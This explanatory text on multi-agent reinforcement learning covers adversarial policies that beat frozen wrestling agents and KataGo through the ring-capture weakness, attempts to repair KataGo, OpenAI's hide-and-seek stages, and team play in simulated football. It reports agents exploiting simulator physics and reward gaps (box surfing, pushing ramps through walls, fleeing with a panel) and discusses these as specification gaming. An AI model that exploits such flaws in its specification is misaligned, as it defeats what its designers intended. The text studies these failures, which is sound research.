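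Bansal and colleagues noticed that, even with older opponents included in training, agents trained for a very long time became good against their particular opponent but did poorly against opponents from runs with other random seeds. To address this, they trained three policies together, each against past and present versions of all three. In humanoid sumo, the best policy from such a group did much better than the best of three trained separately. In ant sumo, the two were about equal, perhaps because ants from different runs fight in similar ways.

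However, every opponent in these tests had learned in much the same way. *DiffFP* (2025) points out that Bansal and colleagues did not study exploitability, which is how much better an opponent could do by training specifically against a policy than it would do against ideal play.

### Winning without standing up

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained an attacker against agents that Bansal and colleagues had already trained and released. The policies of these victim agents were frozen, so the attacker could treat its opponent as a fixed part of the environment and learn as in an ordinary single-agent problem. The attacker could observe the victim's actions but not its parameters. It was rewarded for a win and penalized for a loss or a draw, with no reward for standing or moving.

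Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The victims had trained for 680 to 1,360 million steps, so each attacker received less than 3 percent as much training.

In You Shall Not Pass, the ordinary blocker had won 47 percent of its games, while the new one won 86 percent without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. In Kick and Defend, the attacking goalkeepers never stood up either.

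Perhaps the runner simply fails against anything unfamiliar. To test this, Gleave and colleagues tried an opponent that moved at random and one that did not move at all. Both won less than 1 percent of games in sumo and in you shall not pass, so strangeness alone was not enough. (In kick and defend they won 30 to 50 percent, so the kickers must have missed a lot of shots without any help.)

In a second test, the researchers hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the runner's observation of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical starting position, and left everything else unchanged.

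| | Runner observes the blocker | Blocker's position masked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blocker wins | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial blocker wins | 86% | 1% |

The runner does worse against an ordinary blocker when it cannot observe the blocker, but far better against the adversarial one. The adversarial blocker therefore succeeds mainly by adopting postures that produce observations to which the runner's policy responds badly, and it hardly obstructs the runner physically. The activity inside the runner's network also differed markedly from its activity against normal opponents.

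The attack worked less well elsewhere. A humanoid sumo wrestler loses at once if it falls, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 percent of bouts while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the kneeling wrestler won 62 and 45 percent of bouts, less than ordinary opponents did. Attacks on ants mostly failed, and Gleave and colleagues suspect the reason is that an ant has fewer joints with which to influence what its opponent observes. They report the best of five training runs for each victim, so a typical run would do worse.

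Gleave and colleagues counted every stopped runner as a win for the blocker, while the original reward gave no points to a blocker that had fallen. Under the original reward, a blocker that lies down and stops the runner 86 percent of the time averages −140 points per game, while the ordinary blocker averages −60 if it is always standing when it wins. Lying down was therefore a poor strategy in the original training, so the runner probably had little practice against it. The runner's reward is the same under both sets of rules, so its losses are real. The standing requirement may therefore have left runners with a weakness that nobody noticed.

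Gleave and colleagues then retrained the runner against the new blocker, whose win rate dropped to about 10 percent, but the runner could no longer play well against the ordinary one. Training against both blockers mostly fixed this, although the ordinary blocker still won 57 percent of games, about nine points more than before. When the researchers repeated the attack on the retrained runners, new blockers won at least as often as the first had. These lay flat and tripped the runner, which is closer to blocking than what the first one did.

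### The same attack on a Go program

The simulated wrestlers were clumsy by human standards, and a better player might not have had the same weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this possibility on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play and combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Its search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines for each move.

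The first attacker won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 percent as much computation as KataGo. It won by making KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. Once KataGo had a simple rule against passing early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

Wang and colleagues then trained a second attacker against the repaired program. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The second attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The attacker won 97 percent of games against the original program at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays far better than the best humans. At 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72 percent of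 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

This attacker beats KataGo, which beats human professionals, who beat amateurs. Amateurs easily beat the attacker, however, so no single ranking of strength fits them all.

Self-play is a poor way to find this kind of weakness. It raises a policy's average result against the opponents it meets:

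maximise over π: the average of W(π, μ) for opponents μ met in training

where W(π, μ) is the win rate of policy π against opponent μ. Playing well against anyone is a different objective:

maximise over π: the lowest W(π, μ) for any possible opponent μ

If ring positions decide one self-play game in 10,000, a player that misplays every one of them loses at most 0.01 percentage points of its average win rate, so training does little to correct the fault. But an attacker can win nearly every game by steering towards a ring. KataGo's developer gives much the same explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, saying that rings are rare in self-play and that what the network learns from ordinary fights between groups does not carry over to them well enough.

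### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from ring positions. In May 2023, the attacker won none of its 50 games against a retrained network, even when that network used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47 percent of its games against the network at 4,096 visits.

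Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three kinds of defence. They attacked later KataGo networks that had received more training on ring positions. They ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to train against each other. And they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly, because one theory blamed the fault on KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. New attackers beat all of them, here with 65,536 visits per move:

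| Defence | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | 27% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The December 2023 figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI. The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the attackers differed in how long they trained and where they started. All four attackers won by capturing rings. Tseng and colleagues note that the differences between the rings hardly matter to a human defender, yet each variation beat a program that had learned to handle earlier ones.

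The defences made attacks harder. One attacker trained from an early starting point beat the nine-round defender in 81 percent of games at 512 visits, but in only 4 percent at 4,096. Still, the program can lose because of a fault that an amateur could learn to avoid in an afternoon, so it is hard to call it repaired. Since the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues regard self-play as a likely remaining cause, though they do not rule out that another network design would help.

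Another remedy is to train against a wider group of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) tests two ways of doing this in the fighting game Street Fighter. League training keeps a population of agents, while PSRO repeatedly adds a strategy that does well against the existing pool. Both produced agents that were harder to exploit than one trained in single-player mode. But based on attacks by trained agents and by people, the paper concludes that existing methods still struggle to learn strategies that cannot be exploited.

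Using an attacker to find an agent's weaknesses is harder in cooperative games, because the attacker can ruin the shared score by sabotage without exposing any fault in its partner. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) presents a method that prevents this self-sabotage and still finds weaknesses in trained policies. Agents can also fail with unfamiliar partners when no one is attacking them.

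### How much depends on a frozen victim

These attackers arguably had an unfair advantage. They trained for millions of steps against a policy that could not adapt, and almost any fixed strategy in a complicated game has some weakness. Littman's challengers had the same advantage when they beat his grid football agents.

The reply is right about what the win rates measure. Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position, and their second attacker used about 2,200 days of computation on a single graphics processor, or 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. No ordinary opponent gets that much practice. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had exploited the ring weakness before, although enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019. The attacker's 97 percent win rate is therefore weak evidence of how KataGo would do against an ordinary new opponent.

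However, freezing a policy does not necessarily make it beatable. In a fair zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy would still break even however long an attacker trained against it. Other policies fall short of this to different degrees. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained attackers against frozen copies of an agent for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game in which an attacker could earn at most 2 points per round, by winning every round with its own bid. Attackers averaged about 1 point against a copy trained for only 10,000 steps, and less and less against copies with more self-play training. All the copies were frozen, so freezing cannot explain the difference. These scores are only lower bounds on how exploitable each copy was, since a better attacker might have earned more.

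An attack also doesn't require long access to its target once someone has found it. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 percent of games without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, normally a hopeless handicap. The computer attacker won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs it had never trained against. Those rates are low, but an attacker that loses to amateurs would be expected to win almost no games.

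Frozen victims are also realistic. Gleave and colleagues point out that engineers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it, so that further training cannot introduce new faults. Tseng and colleagues propose an alternative, a victim that keeps learning while it is under attack, but did not test it. Their nine-round experiment gives some reason to try it, because finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defender against them.

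## Hide-and-seek with movable boxes and ramps

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) gave their agents loose boxes and ramps, whereas the wrestlers of Bansal and colleagues had little to use except their own bodies. Two teams played hide-and-seek, and each could move these objects to change the other's surroundings. Over several hundred million episodes, the teams went through six stages of strategy and counter-strategy. The OpenAI researchers had expected no new strategies after the fourth stage.

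### The rules and the score

The game takes place in the MuJoCo simulator, on a square floor with fixed walls and rooms that a program lays out at random. Each team has one to three agents. The floor also holds ramps and boxes, and some of the boxes are long enough to serve as wall panels. An agent moves by applying a force to itself along the floor and by turning on the spot. It can also grab an object, which stays attached to the agent until the agent lets go, or lock an object in place, and only the team that locked it can unlock it.

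Each agent receives the positions and speeds of other agents and objects as numbers rather than images, but only for those in front of it and in its line of sight. It also receives distance readings from a ring of simulated range sensors. During training, the network that estimates the average return from each state can also use information about hidden objects, which makes it easier to tell whether an action did better than average. The policy never receives that information.

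An episode lasts 240 steps. For the first 96 steps (40 percent), the seekers cannot move and no agent scores. At each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider receives +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. Every seeker receives the opposite. An agent that strays too far outside the play area receives −10.

Suppose the seekers see at least one hider in 30 of the 144 scored steps and none in the other 114. Each hider then scores 114 − 30 = 84, and each seeker scores −84. The scores are the same whether the seekers see one hider or all three in those 30 steps, so one visible hider is enough to lower the whole team's score.

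This formula has no term for boxes, ramps or locks, so anything the agents learn to do with them is emergent. The rest of the specification strongly encourages building, though, because it gives hiders loose panels, a lock and 96 free steps. According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (2019), the researchers had predicted that the agents would make forts.

### Six stages

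| Stage | New behaviour | Episodes so far | Effect on the other team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase, hiders run away | From the start | Hiders in the open spend many steps in view |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and walls and lock them | About 25 million | Chasing no longer brings the hiders into view |
| 3 | Seekers push a ramp up to a shelter and climb over | About 100 million | Hiders have to deal with ramps as well as walls |
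| 4 | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them | About 110 million | Seekers have no ramp they can bring to a shelter |
| 5 | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | About 380 million | A single unlocked box can defeat a shelter |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | About 458 million | Seekers have nothing left to ride |

The first five counts come from Baker and colleagues. The last comes from Quanta Magazine, which puts the fifth stage a little later, at almost 390 million. Hiders also found a second way to counter the ramps, by taking them inside the shelter.

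Such a sequence is an autocurriculum, a series of ever harder tasks that learning agents create for one another. Each new strategy changed which actions were worth learning for the opposing team, so nobody had to arrange the tasks by difficulty, the way Heess and colleagues ordered their hurdles.

The scoring rule shows how this works for ramps. In the first stage, a seeker that fiddles with a ramp wastes steps that it could spend chasing, so training discourages it. Once the hiders sit in a closed shelter, a seeking team that chases scores −144. A team that wanders about with a ramp also scores −144, so playing with ramps no longer costs anything. Suppose that after 100 scored steps, one seeker happens to get over the wall and keeps the hiders in view for the remaining 44. Its team scores −100 + 44 = −56, which is 88 points better than usual, so training begins to favour the ramp. (The example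 ignores discounting.)

The fifth stage appeared about 270 million episodes after the fourth, more than twice as many episodes as the first four stages took together. Baker and colleagues write that they originally believed ramp defence would be the last stage. The rules allowed surfing from the first episode, but someone who stopped training at 200 million episodes would not have seen it, and could reasonably have reported that locking up the ramps solves the game. A long period without new strategies is therefore weak evidence that a specification allows no more unexpected ones.

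The score alone would not have shown whether the agents were still improving. One team's gain is the other's loss, so the average reward can stay flat whether both sides improve or neither does. OpenAI points out this ambiguity in its post on the project, *Emergent tool use from multi-agent interaction* (2019). Measuring how far objects moved and how many the agents locked is more informative, but these measures can also mislead, since the total distance a box moves doesn't show where the agents took it.

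### How an agent can ride a box

A person standing on a sledge cannot move it across flat ground by pulling on it, because the sledge pulls back with the same force and the two forces cancel for the person and sledge together. The person has to put a foot on the ground and push.

The hide-and-seek agents have no feet. The simulator moves an agent by adding a force directly to its body, whether or not the agent is touching the floor, and no other object receives the opposite force. When an agent stands on a box and grabs it, the force on the agent moves them both. With m for the mass of the rider, M for the mass of the thing ridden and a for their acceleration, the two cases are

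person tugging at a sledge: (m + M)a = F − F = 0

agent holding a box: (m + M)a = F − friction

If the force F is greater than the friction between the box and the floor, the box slides off with the agent on top.

The boxes are too high to climb without a ramp. By the fourth stage the hiders lock the ramps far from their shelter, a defence that works only if a ramp must be next to the shelter to be useful. A locked ramp can't be moved, but an agent can still walk up it. The seekers learn to bring a box to the locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the shelter. From the top of the box they can also see over walls.

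Baker and colleagues could have added a rule that agents can push themselves along only while touching the floor. That rule would probably have ended the sequence at the fourth stage. It might also have affected the third, because an agent that can push itself in mid-air can clear a wall more easily.

### Teamwork, scale and variety

The videos show hiders working on different parts of one shelter. Baker and colleagues report that larger teams of hiders locked 25 and 36 percent more boxes. Going from two hiders to three adds 50 percent more agents, and going from one to two adds 100 percent, so the number of locked boxes grew more slowly than the team. Some shortfall is natural, since a shelter needs only so many boxes and the agents can get in each other's way. However, two agents that each lock the nearest box would also lock more boxes than one agent, so the figures are consistent with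 a division of labour but do not establish it. Research on simulated football has produced more direct statistics for detecting teamwork.

Scale mattered a great deal. In the experiments on scale, an agent needed 132.3 million episodes, or nearly 32 billion steps at 240 steps per episode, to reach the fourth stage. The table above gives 110 million episodes, so its counts are better read as rough milestones than as fixed properties of the game.

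Batch size, the amount of experience used in each update, affected whether the agents reached the fourth stage. OpenAI found that agents trained with batch sizes of 8,000 and 16,000 never reached it in the number of episodes allotted. From 32,000 upwards, a larger batch made little difference to the number of episodes needed, but it shortened the training time considerably. One plausible explanation is that useful accidents are rare. If a seeker gets over a wall in only one episode in many thousands, a small batch usually contains no such episode, and when it does contain one, random variation in the other episodes can easily obscure its effect on the update. The seekers' slow discovery of surfing suggests that the small batches might have succeeded eventually, but the researchers did not run them long enough to find out.

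In the full game, the team sizes, objects and wall layout varied from episode to episode. When Baker and colleagues reduced this variation, fewer of the six stages appeared. This makes sense for a skill that begins by accident, because a ramp that starts in many different places will sometimes start close to a shelter, where a clumsy shove is enough to make it useful. Heess and colleagues varied their terrain mainly to make gaits sturdier, whereas here the variation also helped the agents discover new behaviour.

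To test whether agents would build without competition if they had another incentive to try new things, the researchers trained some with count-based exploration. This method counts the states an agent has visited and rewards it for reaching rarely visited ones. In the simplest version, the count covered only the positions of the boxes, so agents could earn reward only by moving a box to a new place. OpenAI reports that these agents moved objects around in a seemingly undirected fashion. When the count covered everything that the hide-and-seek agents observe, the exploration agents did even less of interest with the objects.

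This comparison favours competition as a source of recognisable behaviour, but it isn't quite fair. A shelter is one of a huge number of possible box arrangements, and an agent rewarded for novelty has no reason to prefer it or stay in it. In hide-and-seek, a shelter helps hiders stay out of sight. Novelty seeking can still be useful, since an agent rewarded for reaching new states may well learn to move boxes sooner than one that has no reason to move them until an opponent makes them useful.

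### Exploits of the simulator and the boundary

OpenAI says in its post that building environments is hard and that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit them or the physics engine. It gives four examples, which Packt Hub, a technology news site, reproduced in 2019.

Box surfing is one of them. In another, hiders took a box and ran away with it forever. Dharna and colleagues report that in early versions the floor was endless, and the hiders used their head start to grab a wall panel and run, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. By this account the hiders always won, but according to OpenAI's caption the trick appeared only in rare cases, perhaps because the two describe different versions of the game. The researchers put walls around the play area and added the −10 penalty for leaving it. A hider earns +1 for each step it stays hidden, so if the penalty applies at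 every step outside, a hider that runs away loses a net 9 points per step. If the penalty applied only once, a hider could lose 10 points, stay out of sight for all 144 scored steps and still finish with 134.

The other two exploits involve ramps. Hiders learned to get rid of a ramp by pushing it into a corner of the play area at the right angle, which made it pass through the simulated wall. Seekers learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

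Hiders can push a ramp out through the wall or lock it at the edge, as they do in the fourth stage. Either way, the seekers lose a ramp they could carry to a shelter, which improves the hiders' score. The reward formula therefore does not distinguish a clever defence from a fault in the collision software. The researchers could recognise the fault because they expected walls to be solid, a property the simulator only approximated.

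### Is surfing ingenious or is it specification gaming?

Baker and colleagues count surfing as the fifth stage in their main result, which they offer as evidence of increasingly sophisticated strategy. In their discussion, they also list it, alongside running away behind a box, among unwanted behaviours that exploit small inaccuracies in the environment's design. Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team had not expected surfing to happen, "but it was exciting when it did."

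Dharna and colleagues treat the behavior as a fault. They classify hide-and-seek as a case of agents exploiting a weak environment rather than a badly chosen reward, and they say the designers wanted strategies a person might try, which didn't rely on flaws in the physics engine. They concede that the running hiders could fit either category, because the designers fixed that problem by changing both the reward and the play area.

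Specification gaming, as Krakovna and colleagues define it, fails to achieve the intended outcome. A seeker is meant to find the hiders, and a seeker that surfs on a box does find them, unlike the boat in CoastRunners, which never finished its race. The hiders could also counter surfing within the rules. They learned to lock the boxes, and the contest continued. If a seeker could have used a scoring bug to make hiders count as visible, the hiders would have had no counter to learn.

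But the researchers wanted more from the project than a strong seeker. They concluded that such competition can lead to "physically grounded and human-relevant behavior", as Packt Hub quotes them. Surfing is poor evidence for that conclusion, because no physical robot could move a box by pushing on nothing. For this second aim, the specification gap is in the rule for movement, not in the reward for seeing hiders.

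Surfing is a good strategy if the aim is to play the game as the researchers built it, but a failure of the game if the aim is to model the physical world. Calling it "creative" hides that failure, which matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to train a robot in such a simulator. The case also shows how hard it is to follow the sensible advice to write down one's intention beforehand. The researchers had no view about surfing in advance because, as OpenAI puts it, there were strategies that "we did not know our environment supported".

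In a variant of the game, Baker and colleagues added food for the agents to collect, and the hiders learned to trap the seekers in a corner. People would not call this hide-and-seek, but the reward depends only on whether a seeker has a line of sight to a hider, and a wall around the seekers blocks that view as well as a wall around the hiders does. When there is food outside, walling in the seekers works better because the hiders can still collect it.

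### What the transfer tests found

Pushing a ramp to a wall in order to climb over it is tool use in a modest sense, as the agent moves an object to reach a goal that it could not otherwise reach. In a stronger sense, tool use implies some grasp of what a ramp or a barrier is good for, which an agent could apply to a new goal. Baker and colleagues built five tests that bear on the stronger claim:

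- In object counting, the agent watches boxes disappear from view to one side or the other and has to predict how many went each way.
- In lock and return, it has to find a box, lock it and go back to where it started.
- In sequential lock, it has to discover the order in which it must lock several boxes.
- In construction from a blueprint, it has to move boxes onto marked sites.
- In shelter construction, it has to build a shelter of boxes around a cylinder.

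"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" gave a policy trained in hide-and-seek further training on each of five tests and compared it with two baselines, one first trained with a count-based exploration reward and the other starting from scratch. The hide-and-seek policy did slightly better than both on lock and return, sequential lock and construction from a blueprint. On object counting it did slightly worse than the policy first trained for exploration. On shelter construction it reached the same final score as the baselines and learned no faster.

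The agents had spent hundreds of millions of episodes in a game that rewards good shelters, yet this gave them no advantage when they had to build a shelter around something other than themselves. The researchers also tested policies saved at different stages of the game. Policies from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well on the construction tasks, which further weakens the case for transferable tool use. Any small advantage hide-and-seek gave on those tasks may therefore come from more basic skills, such as moving around and keeping track of objects.

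The agent can clearly move objects precisely, but OpenAI suggests that its network may store this skill in a form so entangled with everything else about hide-and-seek that a little further training cannot separate it. If so, the tests measure how easily a skill transfers to a new setting, and a low score doesn't show that the skill is absent. This seems right, but much of what usually impresses people about tool use in a crow or a child is how easily the skill is reused. In that sense, calling the agent's behavior "tool use" overstates it.

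Opinions at the time were divided. Danny Lange, who ran AI work at the video game company Unity Technologies, told Quanta Magazine that the tool use was impressive and wondered whether such systems might one day invent a ladder. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss firm Nnaisense, saw no groundbreaking methods and thought the result unsurprising after the successes in the video games Dota and StarCraft. Marc Toussaint of the University of Stuttgart asked whether such work aims to produce agents fitted to one niche, as evolution does, or agents that can solve problems they have never met. The transfer tests suggest that these agents were fitted to one niche. Igor Mordatch, who worked on the project with Baker, said it was not clear that the agents organise their knowledge as people do, and Baker said he considered them very far from anything intelligent.

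### Repeating the game, with and without reinforcement learning

Few groups have the computing power for 32 billion steps of practice, which has made the experiment hard to check. The closest replication is in *SRL* (2023), a paper about software for running reinforcement learning on thousands of processor cores. It used the same game, network design and training settings as the original. Agents again went from running and chasing to locking boxes, using ramps and then locking ramps, and they reached the last stage up to five times faster than OpenAI had reported. Ramp locking took almost twice as long to emerge when the floor was twice as large and the computing power stayed the same.

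This replication is good evidence that the first four stages were not due to luck, though it is not fully independent because Yi Wu worked on both projects. It stops at ramp locking and describes the original as having found four stages, so it does not check the surfing result. The other training systems the team tried could not run the experiment at the required scale.

A smaller project, *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023), claims to have produced such strategies with about one-twentieth of OpenAI's batch size. However, in its version a seeker earns 0.001 for every frame in which it sees a hider, and the episode ends when it touches one. These rules are closer to tag than to the original game, so the two projects' computation cannot be compared directly. Unless touching a hider earns a large enough bonus, the new rules also reward a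 seeker more for following a hider than for catching it, because a catch ends the episode and stops the reward.

In *AgentGarten*, Chi, Miao and colleagues (2026) returned to the game with a different kind of agent, a pretrained model that had already learned about objects and tools from web-scale data. The agent sees the scene from its own position, in images that a neural network generates from the simulator's geometry, and acts by writing short Python programs. A single hider prepares the scene and then hands over to a single seeker.

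After each round of five games, the agent in each role reviews what it did and saw, works out what went wrong, and writes its lessons into notes called a playbook, which it receives in the next round. The model's parameters stay fixed between games. Hiders used panels to build a shelter by round 4 (at most 20 games), and seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10 (at most 50 games). The agents of 2019 took roughly 25 million and 100 million episodes, respectively. In one game a seeker jumped from a ramp, fell short, moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

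*AgentGarten* presents this in its abstract as a substantial gain in learning efficiency. The body of the paper warns against treating the numbers as a direct ratio, because the earlier agents started from random parameters and had to discover everything, while the new ones only had to apply knowledge they already had. The new agents' behaviour is also harder to call emergent. No reward term specifies a shelter in either case, but the new agents use a model trained on web data, which includes many descriptions of barricades and ramps, and quite possibly accounts of the 2019 experiment itself. The milestones come from a single recorded run, and the paper reports no surfing.

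The newer agents can apply general knowledge about ramps to a scene they have hardly practised in, an ability that did not show up in transfer tests of the older agents. Their written lessons are also much easier to inspect than a policy network. Chi and colleagues used the same procedure in four other simulated worlds for four rounds each. Results were mostly better by the end, but progress was uneven. An agent driving a wheel loader in a quarry scored 30 out of 100 in the first round, 0 in the second, 30 in the third and 90.9 in the fourth. Each round had only one episode, so some of that rise could be luck.

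## Team play in simulated football

The box counts from hide-and-seek don't show whether the hiders divided the work. Football offers better ways to check for teamwork, because players have to decide who goes for the ball and where the others should be, and analysts of the human game already have statistics for passing and positioning. Researchers at DeepMind trained simulated two-a-side teams that learned to pass, although the main experiments included no reward specifically for passing.

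### Selecting agents that win

A match result is a poor signal to learn from because a single number summarizes thousands of actions. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues faced this problem in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), where they trained agents to play Capture the Flag, a team mode of the video game Quake III Arena. Players run to the opposing base, touch the flag and carry it home. They can also tag opponents to send them back to their base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. Each agent received only the image on its screen and the points the game awarded it. Agents trained on the match result alone learned nothing.

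The researchers therefore gave every agent an internal reward, with a separate weight for each of 13 game events, such as picking up the flag or tagging an opponent. They left the choice of weights to population-based training, which works as follows:

1. Start a population of agents (30 in this case) with different random parameters, reward weights and training settings.
2. Let them play with and against each other, while each improves its own policy by reinforcement learning on its own internal reward.
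3. Rate every agent by its match results.
4. Replace a weak agent with a copy of a better one, and change the copy's reward weights and settings slightly at random.
5. Return to step 2.

Reinforcement learning is the inner loop and selection is the outer loop. They pursue different objectives, which in simplified notation are

inner loop: choose the policy to maximise E[ Σ γᵗ · w(pₜ) ]

outer loop: choose w to maximise P(the agent's team wins)

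where pₜ stands for the game points at step t and w turns them into internal reward.

Suppose one agent's reward weights are 5 for picking up a flag and 1 for bringing it home, while another agent's are 1 for picking it up and 5 for bringing it home. The first agent rushes for the flag at every chance and often gets tagged on the way back. It may collect more internal reward than the second agent and still lose to it. The outer loop selects agents by wins, not internal reward, so the second agent's weights spread through the population.

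Selecting agents by whether they win gives some protection against the kind of gap OpenAI found in its boat race. If boats were ranked by finishing position, those that circled in the lagoon would soon drop out of the population, however many points they collected. But the designers still have to define winning correctly, because no part of the procedure checks this outer objective.

Over 450,000 games, the evolved weight on picking up the opposing flag started large and later fell, while the reward for tagging and the penalty for an opposing capture both doubled. Following a team-mate who carried the flag became common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. Defending the home base became more common towards the end, as the penalty for an opposing capture rose. This defending is less surprising because the agents' own reward formula now came close to rewarding it directly, though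 no person had chosen the weight.

On maps new to both sides, two agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than two experienced human players. Two professional games testers practised for twelve hours against a fixed pair of agents and won only 25 percent of games. The agents had faster reactions and steadier aim, but they still won more often than people after Jaderberg and colleagues reduced the agents' tagging accuracy to a human level. The evidence that they could cooperate with human partners is thinner. A human and an agent together had about a 5 percent chance of beating two agents, and they could win even if the human contributed little.

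### Football with simple bodies

In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) applied the method to football with a population of 32 agents. Each player was a sphere with two fixed arms and a box for a head. It could accelerate, turn and jump, and it kicked by spinning so that an arm hit the ball. For each match, the researchers drew all four players at random from the population, so an agent had to cooperate with many different team-mates.

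Each part of the reward also had its own discount factor. With a step every 0.05 seconds, γ = 0.9 reduces a reward one second away to 12 percent of its value, while γ = 0.995 leaves 90 percent. An agent can therefore discount the reward for running to the ball steeply and the reward for goals only slightly. During training, the outer loop shifted the emphasis from short-term rewards towards the result of the game. The players moved randomly at first, then chased the ball, and later showed some cooperation.

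This took at least 40 billion steps of experience. Samtani, Leiva and Ruiz-del-Solar (2021), in *Learning to Play Soccer From Scratch*, report good play in the same game after slightly under 40 million steps. They first trained a player alone, then trained one against that player. In the third stage, they trained a pair against two players from the second stage, who had never played with a team-mate. They also used a much more detailed reward.

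The researchers' reward formula gives a bonus only the first time the player comes within kicking distance of the ball, which prevents the repeated touching seen in Murphy's footballer. After that, it rewards changes in distance, much like the safe form of shaping that Murphy sets out, and subtracts 0.1 at every step. The thousandfold saving is impressive, but part of it comes from the knowledge of football that the researchers gave the agents.

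### Humanoids trained in three stages

In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) replaced the spheres with humanoids that have 56 powered joints. The policy sets a target position for each joint every 30 milliseconds. If those targets are random, the humanoid collapses, so it would rarely reach the ball or score. The researchers split the training into three stages.

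The first stage used about 1 hour and 45 minutes of motion capture from acted football scenes. The researchers cut it into 1,245 snippets of 4 to 8 seconds and trained a separate policy to copy each one. They then compressed these policies into a single controller, which turns a list of 60 numbers (a "motor intention") into commands for the joints. The controller then stayed fixed while later policies chose the 60 numbers, so even random choices tended to produce something like human movement.

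In the second stage, players practised four drills on their own. They followed a moving target, dribbled the ball close to a moving target, shot at goal with at most three touches, and kicked the ball to a distant spot. The researchers took the best player from each drill and trained a copy of it that could not observe the target. The dribbling copy, for example, dribbled in no particular direction.

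The third stage was two-a-side football in a population of 16. Each agent's inner objective was, in simplified form,

J = Σₖ αₖ · Gₖ − λ · D

where Gₖ is the return from reward k with its own discount factor, αₖ is its weight, and D measures how far the player's behaviour departs from a mixture of the four drill policies. There were four rewards:

- +1 for a goal scored
- −1 for a goal conceded
- the player's speed towards the ball, if it is the nearest player on its team
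- the ball's speed towards the opposing goal

The outer loop adjusted the weights, the discount factors, λ and the mixture of drills. It scored the agents only by wins, draws and losses.

Ranking the agents took some care because results can be circular. In the 2019 experiments, team A won or drew 59.7 percent of its games against team B, B won or drew 71.1 percent against team C, and C won or drew 65.3 percent against A. Counting draws makes each advantage look larger than it is. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock rises in an ordinary ranking if enough scissors players join the tournament. Liu and colleagues therefore used Nash averaging, which finds the mixture of agents that no other mixture can beat on average and rates each agent by its expected result against that mixture. Adding copies of a weak agent then doesn't change the ratings. From time to time, the lowest-rated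 agent copied the network of another agent chosen at random.

Calling the resulting football "emergent" would be too generous to some of it.

| Behaviour | What the designers supplied |
|---|---|
| Running and turning like a person | Motion capture and the following drill |
| Getting up after a fall | About 100 snippets with dives, slide tackles and players standing up again |
| Dribbling and shooting | A drill for each |
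| Kicking to a distant spot | A drill |
| Going for the ball | A reward for the nearest player |
| Moving the ball upfield | A reward for the ball's speed towards goal |
| Choosing to kick to a team-mate | No drill or reward |
| Moving into space to receive the ball | No drill or reward |

The last two rows are the interesting ones, but the reward formula helps somewhat even there. A player 3 metres from the ball earns reward for running at it, while a team-mate 5 metres away earns nothing for doing the same unless it becomes the nearer of the two. The team-mate can therefore go elsewhere without losing that reward. Liu and colleagues reasonably say that these rewards do not directly encourage coordination, but rewarding only the nearest player removes one reason to crowd the ball. None of their training schemes drops this condition, so it is hard to say how much it matters.

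### From chasing the ball to passing it

Training ran for 80 billion steps, which took about six weeks. In the first 24 hours, the players learned to run, get up and win the ball. After six hours, they recovered from 80 percent of falls. They also got worse at sharing the work, because each chased the ball and both team-mates often ended up close to it. After that, they began to spread out.

| Measure | Early in training | After 80 billion steps |
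|---|---|---|
| Division of labour | Falls during the first day | Over 0.85 |
| Share of passes longer than 10 m | Under 20% after one day | About 40% |
| Influence of the ball compared with the team-mate | 40 times as large after five hours | Less than 5 times |
| Influence of the ball compared with either opponent | 700 times as large after five hours | About 10 times |
| First kick goes to the team-mate's side | Less than 50% | 60% |

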